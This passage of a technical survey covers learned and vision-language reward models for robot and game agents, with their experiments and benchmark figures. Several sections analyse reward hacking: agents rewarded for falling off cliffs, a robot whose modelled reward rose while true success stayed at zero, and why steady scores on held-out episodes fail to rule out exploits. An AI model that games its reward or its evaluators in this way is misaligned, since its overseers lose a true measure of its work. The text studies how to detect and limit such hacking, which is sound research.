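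DeepMind couldn't have adopted that formula unchanged, because the Playhouse has no separate reward for completion. With the corrected term alone, every policy would earn the same total and the agent would have nothing to learn. In *Robo-Dopamine* the progress estimate only guides the agent toward a goal that another reward defines, whereas the Playhouse agent is trained to maximize the utility itself, so any error in the utility becomes part of the agent's goal.

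### Extra losses, swapped instructions and a weaker head

The team trained the reward model on two further objectives at the same time, with equal weight. One was behavioural cloning, for which the network kept the agent's action outputs and continued to predict human players' actions. The other was a matching task much like ViLT's, for which the team made mismatched pairs by taking the words from another episode in the same training batch. They added this task to help the model with new houses, since the rooms and objects are never arranged in quite the same way twice.

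DeepMind also turned training episodes into artificial negative examples, each with a probability of 0.33, by either swapping the setter's instruction for another from the batch or replacing something the solver had said with an unrelated utterance. As with LOReL's swaps, many of these negatives are easy, and few will show the same scene with only "red" changed to "blue" in the instruction. To learn such fine distinctions, the model has to rely on the negative marks that raters gave when an agent picked up the wrong thing.

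The team also tried a reward head that predicted the marks themselves. At each step, it estimated the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark, given the earlier marks. During the agent's training, the head sampled one of the three from these probabilities, and the agent received a reward of 1, −1 or 0 accordingly. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained only by imitation but significantly worse than those trained on utilities. The team calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't explain the gap. One plausible reason is that the head has to predict the exact step at which a rater would click, whereas the comparison loss only requires the click to fall somewhere between two moments. Sampling the rewards also adds noise.

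### Training the agent with a replayed setter

Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than people can supply live, so the team used a method called setter replay. It picks a recorded episode, rebuilds the house as it was, and plays back the human setter's words and movements step by step. The agent acts freely during the playback, and the reward model scores the agent's actions.

A replayed setter cannot respond to the agent. If the agent asks "the white or the red one?", the setter either says nothing or gives a recorded answer to someone else's question. The agent also practises only on recorded instructions. To get around this, the team trained a second agent to imitate setters and let it give the instructions. In live sessions with people, solvers trained with the artificial setter did as well as those trained with replay, but they did worse on a set of deliberately difficult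 instructions.

The agent started from the imitation-trained weights, and each training batch mixed reinforcement learning with more behavioural cloning on human play. The cloning loss had twice the weight of the reinforcement learning loss for movement and fifty times the weight for speech. These ratios don't translate directly into influence, because the two losses have different scales, but they suggest that reinforcement learning adjusted human-like behaviour rather than producing new behaviour. That matters for reward hacking because an imperfect reward is safer when training can reach only a restricted set of policies.

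### How much the agents improved

In live five-minute sessions, people judged 89 percent of the agent's interactions successful. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as 93 percent of the human solvers' rate in some places and 92 percent in others, which implies a human rate of around 96 percent. The agent also finished sooner than one trained by imitation alone.

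On "Position", a scripted task with instructions such as "put the duck next to the ball", imitation stopped improving the agent after about 700,000 updates. Adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. A program checks the outcome, so the gain doesn't depend on human judgments of videos.

A third test used 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to give the agent difficult instructions. The recorded episode played up to a chosen point, and then the agent took over. Each agent had ten attempts per scenario, and raters judged from the video whether it succeeded. The agent trained with the learned reward clearly outperformed the imitation-trained agent, even a version with more than twice as many parameters (165 million against 71 million).

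The team trained four sizes, with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. Performance rose with every increase, and at each size training with the learned reward worked better than imitation alone. But the team enlarged the imitator, the reward model and the final agent together, so the experiment can't show whether a bigger reward model would improve the training of the same agent. The gains were larger for physical tasks than for answering questions.

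### Two rounds of towers, and the limits of the marks

The marks cover only behaviour that raters saw, so the team expects a reward model of this kind to be useful only for judging behaviour close to the current policy's. As the agent changes, people have to mark new episodes.

The team tested this cycle on one kind of request, building a tower. People asked the imitation-trained agent for towers in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked the results. The team used the marks to train a reward model, then trained a new agent. People interacted with that agent for another 66,000 episodes, and the team added the new marks to the old ones and repeated the training. The success rate rose from 28 percent for the imitation-trained agent to 57 percent after one round and 72 percent after two, compared with 61 percent for people.

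The human score is lower than one might expect for a block-stacking game. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) partly explains this with results from a different set of scenarios, where average participants scored about 73 percent and experts close to 100. Some players struggled with the controls, and some raters failed others over minor faults. The second-round agent therefore beat the average participant, but not necessarily a skilled one. It's also unclear whether the second round helped because the new marks came from the improved agent or because they more than doubled the amount of data, since the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

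Another limit is that raters find it easier to judge whether the last few seconds went well than whether a move will help later. The team warns that this could produce a short-sighted agent, which avoids actions that raters have often marked as mistakes even when the goal requires them. For example, the guidelines told raters to mark the solver down for knocking over other objects, so an agent that has to pull a box from the bottom of a pile might learn to leave it there.

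Discounting adds to this. The 2021 agent received 3.75 observations a second. If the later agent ran at the same rate, with one discount step per observation, a reward ten seconds away had about a fifth of the weight of an immediate one. The team suggests collecting judgements over longer stretches but notes that such judgements would be scarcer. Discounting future rewards less would presumably also help, while making learning slower or less stable.

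### Why a stable score on new episodes doesn't rule out reward hacking

As training went on, the agent earned more and more reward from the reward model, and it earned about as much on held-out episodes as on those it had practised on. The team fairly concludes that the agent had not overfitted to particular episodes and instructions. But the same reward model scored both sets, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reward was deserved. Suppose the model wrongly gives a high utility whenever the agent holds a red object close to the camera. An agent that discovers this can do it in any house, and its score will rise just as much on episodes it has never seen.

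Detecting the difference requires a measure that doesn't come from the reward model, such as the scripted tasks. On "Position", real success did rise during training along with the modelled reward, but the scripted tasks cover very little of what people ask for. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compared how different tests rank a set of agents with how live human judges rank them. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the scripted tasks scored 0.64 and the replayed scenarios with human raters scored 0.81. It tested variants of the imitation-trained agent. The 0.81 may not carry over to agents that have spent a long time maximising a learned reward, because they might fool raters in ways that imitation-trained agents do not.

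The live sessions are the strongest evidence that the agent improved. The raters whose marks trained the reward model had watched from the solver's viewpoint. If an object looked in place only from that angle, the marks and the reward model could contain the same error. A setter in a live session has an avatar and can look from somewhere else. The setter also chose the task and knows what the instruction was supposed to mean. Setters reported more successes for the agent trained with the reward model than for the imitator, and they would have had no reason to do so if the rise in modelled reward had come mostly from exploits.

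This makes large-scale reward hacking unlikely in these agents, but smaller amounts could still be present. An agent's success rate can rise even when part of its extra reward comes from the reward model's errors, and yes-or-no judgements of finished agents don't show how large that part is. A better test would have people rate the agent at regular intervals during training, to see whether their ratings level off or fall while the modelled reward keeps rising.

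## Pretrained image-text models used directly as the reward

DeepMind's Playhouse reward model took more than five million human marks to train. In late 2023, two teams tried to do without such marks. They used frozen, pretrained CLIP-type encoders to reward agents when the camera image matched a description of the task. If this works, adding a new task requires only a one-sentence description.

### How CLIP learns to compare pictures with text

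For the original CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures with their accompanying text and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs. The encoders turn every picture and every text into a vector of the same length, and the training code computes the cosine similarity for all 1.07 billion ways of combining a picture with a text. Only 32,768 of these combinations are real pairs. For picture i, the loss is

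loss = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and text j. The temperature τ is a learned number that sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Each text has a matching loss over all the pictures, and training reduces the average of the two. The encoders therefore learn to give real pairs a higher similarity than mismatched ones.

This training doesn't give similarity scores a fixed meaning, because the loss would stay the same if every similarity in the batch rose by 0.1. A cosine similarity of 0.3 between a camera image and "a robot kneeling" therefore isn't enough by itself to tell whether the robot is kneeling. Most negative examples are also easy to distinguish from the correct match, because two internet captions in a batch seldom differ only in a detail such as the colour of a cup.

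### The cosine as a reward, with a baseline correction

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) rewarded a simulated humanoid robot using the cosine similarity between a text and the current image. The pretrained model encodes a text such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" as a unit vector g and the image as a unit vector s. The reward at each step is their dot product, g · s.

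The image vector also reflects things that have nothing to do with kneeling, such as the background. The team's correction, goal-baseline regularization, uses a second text that describes the scene without the goal, here "a humanoid robot", with vector b. The line through b and g shows what the word "kneeling" changes. The correction moves the image vector towards the nearest point on that line, written proj(s), and then measures how close the result is to the goal:

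R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖²

The strength α ranges from 0, where the formula gives the plain cosine, to 1, where only the image's position along the line counts.

Take invented vectors with three numbers each, where the third number stands for the background. Let b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6, 0). A robot kneeling against an unusual background has the image vector (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), and one standing against a plain background has (0.96, 0, 0.28). The kneeling image falls 80 percent of the way from b to g, and the standing image 2 percent. The rewards are:

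| Image | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, unusual background | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Standing, plain background | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The plain cosine pays more for standing, because the background pulls the kneeling image away from the goal. The correction reverses the order.

In practice, the correction mattered less than this example suggests. It brought the rewards for kneeling closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models, but the agents that learned their tasks did so without it (α = 0). Kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits each reached 100 percent success, as judged by one of the researchers from 100 episodes per task. "Hands on hips" reached 64 percent, while "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" stayed at 0. The correction didn't solve these three tasks, and larger values of α made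 the results worse. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

Success also depended on the graphics, the camera position and the size of the model. Kneeling succeeded 36 percent of the time with the simulator's original colours, 91 percent with more realistic ones, and 100 percent once the team had also moved the camera. Of four CLIP models, only the largest could be used to teach kneeling, and the other three had a success rate of 0 percent. The models' agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size, so a test on stored images would not have shown which one could train the robot.

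### Making the instruction compete with other goals

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP's similarities in a way closer to its training. Their reward model compares the image with the instruction l and with a list of other goals, and turns the similarities into a probability:

p = exp(sₗ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

The sum runs over the instruction and the other goals. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 ends the episode. The team drew the other goals at random from the tasks available in the environment and kept them fixed during training, so the same image always received the same reward.

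Suppose the softmax temperature τ is 0.01, the reward threshold β is 0.9, and the goal is "a red cup", with "a blue cup" and "a book" as the alternative texts. An image of a red cup has similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.20 with the three texts, which gives p = 0.95 and a reward of 1. An image of a blue cup has similarities of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.20, which gives p = 0.05 and no reward. But if "a blue cup" is not among the alternatives, the image of the blue cup gets p above 0.99 and earns the reward. So the choice of alternatives determines which wrong-object failures the reward model can catch.

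The reward also depends on the temperature. With τ = 0.07, the initial value in the original CLIP's training, the image of the red cup gets only p = 0.53 and no reward. Baumli and colleagues don't report their τ or β, so it is hard to judge how strict their reward was.

Agents learned from scratch in the Playhouse and on an emulated Android phone, using only CLIP's rewards. The Playhouse tasks were finding an object, lifting it, and placing it near another object. On the phone, the agent had to open a given app, either from a set of ten common ones or from a larger set that added fifty less familiar ones. Success on held-out goals was measured with the simulators' true rewards.

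Larger models gave better rewards here too. As the reward model grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it made fewer errors on stored Playhouse episodes, and the agents trained on it earned more true reward. On the phone, the prompt "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked clearly better than "Open [app]", probably because internet captions describe pictures and rarely contain commands. An engineer using CLIP may therefore have to rewrite an instruction as a description of its result.

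The true reward rose along with CLIP's reward. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, in the narrow sense that the true reward never fell while CLIP's kept rising. There was still a systematic gap between the two, so the agents received some rewards they hadn't earned.

The methods in both papers are now dated, since most newer reward models start from VLMs, often with further training for the reward task. But researchers still use frozen models, and still ask what happens when a policy trains against those models' errors.

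### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Huang and colleagues got a much less favourable result in 2024. Their agents had to follow lists of instructions in three games: Montezuma's Revenge (an Atari platform game), Minigrid (a grid world) and Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game). The reward came from the cosine similarity between the current instruction and the agent's behaviour. When the rewards for an instruction added up to 2, the agent moved on to the next one. Many small, undeserved rewards could therefore make the agent move on from an instruction it had never completed.

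The team had fine-tuned CLIP on each game, so a lack of adaptation alone doesn't explain its poor results. Agents still collected rewards across wide areas away from the goal. In a room of Montezuma's Revenge where the agent had to fetch a key and leave, it earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. The reward model also gave high scores when the team reversed the order of the frames or put "do not" in front of the instruction, although fine-tuning had included similar pairs as negative examples.

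The table compares agents trained with different additions to the game's own rare rewards. The similarity reward here uses one image at a time. The exploration bonus rewards the agent for seeing new things and doesn't depend on the instructions. Scores summarise success across the steps of each game, and higher is better.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
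| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Corrected similarity | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Corrected similarity and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The uncorrected similarity reward was worse than no added reward in all three games. In Crafter, this happened even though 98 percent of the reward model's positive classifications on stored test pairs were correct. Huang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to unfamiliar situations that agents reach during training. Crafter is a poor test of this explanation, however, because the fixed instructions themselves handicapped the agent. For example, they didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked.

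### Why undeserved rewards do more harm than missing ones

To separate the two kinds of error, the team replaced CLIP with artificial reward models with access to the game's internal state. One failed to reward some of the correct places. Another rewarded all the correct places but also gave a single small reward of 0.1 at certain wrong ones. The false positives reduced the final score more. The comparison isn't quite even, because the team removed rewards from a percentage of the correct places but added false rewards over the same percentage of the whole map, which probably created many more false positives than false negatives.

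Another experiment, in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, avoids this problem. With an exploration bonus and no reward for following instructions, agents reached the exit 100 percent of the time. False positive rewards lowered this rate. It fell to 73.3 percent when agents also received small rewards for getting near each target, and to 16.7 percent when the reward model instead rewarded them for following the instructions in any order. In the second case, agents kept walking to the door for the last instruction's reward without first fetching the key.

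The asymmetry makes sense because the policy learns from the reward model's errors. If the agent is rewarded for falling off a cliff, training makes it fall more often, which earns more undeserved rewards and reinforces the behaviour. If it gets no reward for fetching the key, it loses one useful signal but isn't pushed towards a wrong behaviour. A frozen reward model makes the same false positive each time the agent repeats the behaviour, whereas AGILE's reward model could learn to stop rewarding it.

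Huang and colleagues argue mathematically that false positives can harm learning more than false negatives, building on a 2021 analysis by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan. They treat the added reward as an estimate of how much the agent can still earn from its current state. The analysis gives an upper limit on how much worse a policy can become because of errors in that estimate. Overestimates affect this limit when they lie on the learner's own path, and the learner moves towards them. The effect of underestimates depends on the path the best policy would take, so a poor learner can't increase it by going elsewhere. Because the argument compares upper limits on the damage, it doesn't prove that every false positive is worse than every false negative.

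Missing rewards can be just as harmful if the agent has nothing else to learn from. Without the exploration bonus, agents in the three rooms never reached the exit. Adding a perfect instruction reward raised their success rate to 100 percent. Rejecting doubtful successes therefore makes sense only if enough real successes still earn a reward or something else keeps the agent exploring.

The proposed correction, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), pays at most once per instruction and reduces the payment for instructions that seem to succeed suspiciously often:

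reward = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − f, 0)

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold q, and 0 otherwise. The team sets q from examples of real successes, aiming to accept at least 90 percent of them. The number f is the share of time steps at which the previous version of the policy passed the threshold for that instruction. If "climb the ladder" passed at 40 percent of steps, the reward for a pass is 0.6, rising to 0.98 if it passed at only 2 percent.

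BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid and raised it by 14 percent in Montezuma's Revenge. It lowered the score by 15 percent in Crafter, because survival there requires frequent actions such as drinking, and the correction treats frequency as a warning sign. Compared with the exploration bonus alone, which is a tougher baseline, adding the corrected reward clearly raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge, barely raised it in Minigrid, and greatly lowered it in Crafter. The correction therefore removed a good deal of harm, but the instructions then clearly helped in only one of the three games.

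### The nut that never reached the peg

More recent evidence comes from a VLM that, unlike CLIP, answers questions. In June 2026, Gumbsch and colleagues gave a frozen Qwen3-VL model the frames of an episode and the instruction "pick up a nut and place it onto a peg", and asked it to answer 1 if the robot had finished and 0 if not. In this first experiment, the simulated robot received the VLM's answer as its reward at every time step. Across five training runs, the reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

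The VLM's errors on demonstrations help explain why. The team cut each demonstration into clips that began at the start and ended at different moments. The VLM answered 1 for 5.3 percent of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but for only 0.6 percent of those in which it was. If similar rates held during training, a robot could get more reward by holding the nut in the air than by finishing the task, so training would do little to reinforce finishing even if the robot sometimes managed it.

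Demo2Reward leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction. A second VLM receives the current wording, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five examples of mistakes, and proposes a new wording. The search keeps the new wording if it does better than the current one on the demonstration clips. It tries 100 rewrites in each of ten runs and uses the best result. For the task of placing a nut on a peg, the final wording describes the objects and requires the nut to rest fully on the peg "with no visible separation between them".

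These were the VLM's answers on the clips before and after the search, for tasks in which the search used three demonstrations each:

| Task | Finished clips accepted | Unfinished clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Place a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

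The new wordings eliminated false positives on these clips, but often made the reward model miss many successes. For the square nut, it missed more than nine out of ten finished clips. The search still chose such wordings because it weights rejecting failures a hundred times as heavily as recognizing successes. A model that always outputs 0 scores 1.0000 on this measure, and the chosen wording for the first nut task scores 1.0015. The search also evaluated the wordings on the same few demonstrations it used to choose them, so the absence of false positives doesn't show how the VLM would judge a policy that behaves differently.

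In a stronger test, the team trained new policies, querying the VLM only once, at the end of each episode, because querying it at every step would be too slow on a real robot. Across four simulated tasks, including the nut and peg, policies trained with the rewritten instructions succeeded more often than those trained with the originals, by as much as 40 percent. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success check and gave a success rate 20 percent higher than the original wording after about 100 episodes.

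One of the discovered instructions describes a blue stick as red, apparently because that wording fits the VLM's answers better. Another, for closing a box, adds an unnecessary requirement that the robot lift the box off the table. Policies trained with different wordings still reached similar success rates, but instructions like these could easily fail in another scene. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that a change in visual conditions could make the method overfit its demonstrations, and suggest using several camera angles.

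### How both findings can hold

Baumli and colleagues' finding of no reward hacking doesn't contradict the later failures, partly because of how they defined it. They looked for true reward that falls while the modelled reward rises. In the nut experiment, true success started at zero and could not fall, so the result wouldn't meet that definition even though the policy clearly exploited errors in the modelled reward.

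The tasks also differ in how easily a failure can be mistaken for a success. An open app fills the phone's screen and looks unlike most other apps, but a nut held just above a peg looks a lot like one resting on it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a single image of the agent at the door may not show whether it has fetched the key.

How the reward is given probably matters just as much. Baumli's agents could receive at most 1 per episode, because the episode ended as soon as the probability passed the threshold. The robot with the nut could receive a reward at each of up to 100 steps, so it could be rewarded repeatedly for the same error. Huang's uncorrected reward also let small errors add up. A strict threshold and a single reward per episode limit how much a policy can gain from a false positive, but they don't prevent it from finding one.

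The 2023 result covers only the training that the team ran, and a longer run would have given the agents more chances to find errors in the reward model. But training length can't be the whole explanation, because Huang's agents exploited their reward in Minigrid and Crafter within about a million steps, while Rocamonde's learned to kneel during ten million steps of training. No experiment has changed the task, the rule for giving reward and the training length one at a time with the same reward model, so their relative importance is still a matter of judgement.

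### Using the probability of "True"

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the VLM was to giving the other answer. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a frozen VLM a video and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, then asks whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True". It can be calculated for the video up to any moment, which gives a progress score without any reward training.

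On 150 successful episodes, the score averaged −1.68 (a probability of about 19 percent) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6 percent) with an instruction from another task. The instruction clearly affects the score, but a threshold of 50 percent would probably reject many successes, so engineers have to set the threshold for each VLM and wording. Chen and colleagues also found that the results depend on the answer word and on the formatting that chat systems add around a question.

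With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward's score followed the order of frames in successful episodes with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Asking the same VLM to write percentages gave a correlation of 0.32. A score that only rose with time would also do well on this test, so the paper also tests whether the score separates successes from failures. A version that combined several questions ranked a random success above a random failure about 94 percent of the time.

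Chen and colleagues then used the score to decide which parts of human demonstrations a robot should imitate most closely. This improved results on all six real-world tasks. Successes in ten attempts rose from 7 to 10 for putting a doll in a box, but only from 2 to 3 for a toy car. The robot learned from fixed recordings, so it couldn't try new behaviour and discover what the VLM wrongly accepts. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the score would stay reliable in the kind of training that failed with the nut.

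## RoboReward: a vision-language model trained to grade whole episodes

Engineers can adjust a frozen VLM only by changing the wording of its prompt or the threshold applied to its answers. Training it further on labelled episodes can change much more. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) did this with Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM with three billion parameters. They turned each human label into a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and trained Flamingo to answer yes or no from eight frames covering about seven seconds. Training updated the layers that process images and feed them into the language model, which stayed frozen.

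The team compared Flamingo with a success detector that DeepMind had built specifically for its simulated house, training both on the same 547,000 episodes. Each score below is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so random guessing scores 50 percent. People score about 88 percent because raters sometimes disagree.

| Test episodes | Specially built detector | Flamingo |
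|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks and agents | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Familiar tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

The new tasks contained words that never appeared in training. For example, one involved arranging objects in a square, while the training tasks had only arcs and triangles. The specially built detector learned its word vectors from the training data alone and did no better than guessing. Flamingo's language model had been trained on ordinary text containing such words, which probably explains its advantage, but its score of 59.3 percent is still poor.

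Flamingo was less affected by visual changes than the specially built classifiers were. In tests with a real robot that inserted and removed gears, the team moved the camera from the front of the workspace to the back. Flamingo's accuracy fell by less than 8 points on each of the six tasks, while the classifiers lost between 11 and 48. With the camera in its original position, though, the classifiers were more accurate on all six tasks, by about 15 points on two of them. The hardest test used first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs, and Flamingo's accuracy was 99 percent on its training clips but only 62 percent on new ones.

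Du and colleagues also trained policies to copy only the demonstrations that a detector accepted. For inserting the large gear, Flamingo was 95.0 percent accurate and the special classifier was 99.1 percent accurate, but the policies trained on the demonstrations they accepted succeeded only 30 and 33 percent of the time, respectively. As in the TOPReward experiments, the policies learned from fixed recordings, so these results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. The team wanted researchers to study false positives before using such detectors as rewards.

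### Five grades instead of yes or no

In January 2026, Tony Lee, Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley published *RoboReward*, which trains a VLM to grade a finished episode from 1 to 5:

| Grade | What the final state shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the instruction |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed |
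| 4 | One minor requirement missed |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Using the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place breaks a major requirement. A slightly wrong orientation breaks a minor one.

The team chose this scale after a study in Robomimic, a set of simulated robot tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a predecessor of Qwen3-VL, to predict one of three kinds of reward: success or failure, a continuous progress score, or progress in five steps. The simulator provided the correct labels. The team then used each reward model to train policies on three tasks, with three runs per task.

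Policies trained on continuous or five-step progress scores learned nearly as fast as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal, but policies trained on the learned yes-or-no reward did significantly worse. Since the true yes-or-no signal worked well, the problem must be the learned model's errors. One plausible reason is that a yes-or-no model's mistakes on borderline attempts change the reward more. If an attempt barely succeeds, a yes-or-no model that misjudges it gives no reward, while a five-step model that is off by one still gives a 4. The continuous and five-step scores did about equally well, and the team picked five steps because people can label them more consistently.

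A second experiment tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. The team measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one. If a model gives 4, 2 and 5 to episodes that deserve 5, 2 and 3, it is off by 1, 0 and 2, so its error is 1. Across the three Robomimic tasks, the correlation between lower error and better policy performance was 0.83. In a straight-line fit, error accounts for about 69 percent of the variation in policy performance.

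This is good evidence that a poor reward model becomes more useful as its error falls. But the comparison included only one model at different stages of training and the model it started from, so the correlation doesn't show how to choose between two well-trained models with similar errors. Mean absolute error also counts a 5 for an attempt that deserves a 3 the same as a 3 for an attempt that deserves a 5, although false positives usually do more harm in training. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training on scores from even the best RoboReward model increased wrong-object failures in all three runs, a weakness that the model's average error didn't reveal.

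### Making failures out of successes

Training a reward model to recognize failures requires examples of them, and public robot data contains few. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), the main source for RoboReward, combines about a million demonstrations from many laboratories and 22 kinds of robot. All the episodes the team took from it were successes. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that recording failures takes robot time and can be dangerous. When failures do happen, researchers often filter them out, because most researchers collect data to train policies by imitation.

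*RoboReward* makes failures from the successful videos in two ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. Suppose a robot puts a pepper into a pot on the stove. With the original instruction, the video deserves a 5. If the instruction becomes "place pepper in the shelf", the same video gets only partial credit, at most a 3 under the rubric, because the robot moved the right object to the wrong place. If the instruction becomes "clean the pot on the stove", the grade is 1, because the robot didn't clean the pot. An instruction to put some other vegetable from the counter into the pot would also give a 1, because the robot handled the wrong object.

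Several language models produce these instructions in four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans an alternative instruction for each grade from 1 to 4, so that the video comes closer to fulfilling each one than the one before.
3. A small Qwen3 language model writes out the instructions, one at a time.
4. GPT-5 mini checks them against the video. If the grades don't fit, the process starts again.

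The new instructions must mention only objects visible in the video. This avoids a weakness of LOReL's swapped instructions, which a model could often reject just because an object was missing. The process is too slow to run while a robot is training, so the team ran it once and trained smaller models to reproduce the grades in a single pass.

The second way to make a failure is to keep the instruction and cut a successful video short, which the team did at early, middle and late points in each one. A pepper video that stops just after the gripper closes might get a 2, and one that stops with the pepper held over the pot might get a 3. GPT-5 mini checks these grades too. The shortened videos should help prevent errors like those in the nut-and-peg experiment.

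Both methods are limited because every video still shows a robot doing something competently. The pepper never slips out of the gripper, and the pot never tips over. Tian and colleagues similarly criticize another reward model, ReWiND, saying its artificial negatives can't faithfully represent the failures of a policy reacting to its own mistakes. RoboReward's training data does include some real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies on tasks of their choice and score each attempt from 0 to 100. RoboArena supplied 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, about 16 percent.

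### What the training and the benchmark measure

The team trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, with four and eight billion parameters. They froze the vision encoder and updated the fusion and language layers, roughly the reverse of what Du and colleagues had done with Flamingo. Neither team tested the other arrangement on the same data, so it's unclear which generalizes better. RoboReward's language model outputs the grade as text, without a separate reward head.

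To test the models, the team built RoboRewardBench, which has 2,831 episodes from 23 datasets. Human annotators checked every example and discarded those with an unjustified grade. They saw the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's explanation of it, which may have made them more likely to agree. None of the test instructions appeared in training, but all 23 datasets also supplied training examples. The benchmark therefore measures how well RoboReward grades new tasks on robots that appear in its training data.

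The team tested 22 models, including its own two. These are some of the errors from January 2026, where lower is better:

| Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without reward training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
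| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

For comparison, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if all five grades were equally common.

GPT-5 mini's second place calls for some caution because the model helped write and check the test labels. But it also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena, where the grades came from human scores, so its role in labelling can't fully explain its ranking.

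RoboReward 8B's error varied widely between robots, which the average doesn't show. It was only 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks, but 1.394 on a two-armed robot handling towels. On a set of household tasks from Austin, its error was 1.200, compared with 0.100 for Gemini 3 Flash. The towel and Austin datasets each had fewer than 170 training examples, which may have contributed to the high errors, although RoboReward did well (0.493) on another dataset with only 97. The overall score gives every dataset equal weight, so 19 episodes from a wheelchair-mounted arm count as much as 1,000 from RoboArena.

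To find out whether the artificial failures helped, the team trained the 4B model again without some of them:

| Training data for the 4B model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures of either kind | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training without artificial failures made the model worse overall. In that version of the training data, every example from outside RoboArena had a grade of 5, so the model probably learned to give high grades to almost anything the robots in those examples did.

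The whole benefit of adding artificial failures appeared on the OXE datasets, where the test failures were made by the same process as the training failures. On RoboArena, the only part of the benchmark with real failures, adding them made almost no difference. The team concludes that a general reward model needs artificial failures, because RoboArena's real ones come from a single type of robot, but the results support only a narrower conclusion. Artificial failures may still help a model recognize real failures on other robots, but RoboRewardBench has no such episodes to test this.

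### How the ranking changed during 2026

RoboReward 8B no longer has the lowest error. In October 2026, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, reported these results on RoboRewardBench:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 |

Flora-Rewarder, from NVIDIA, is a trained reward model like RoboReward. It starts from a newer and larger VLM, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, and its training also updates the vision encoder. People labelled much of its data, and some of their labels rate the quality of individual actions. Leng and colleagues attribute its lead over GPT-6 Astra to better grading of partially completed tasks. In one example, a robot that should have knocked a bottle off a table only tipped it over. Flora-Rewarder gave the correct grade,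 3, while GPT-6 Astra gave a 1.

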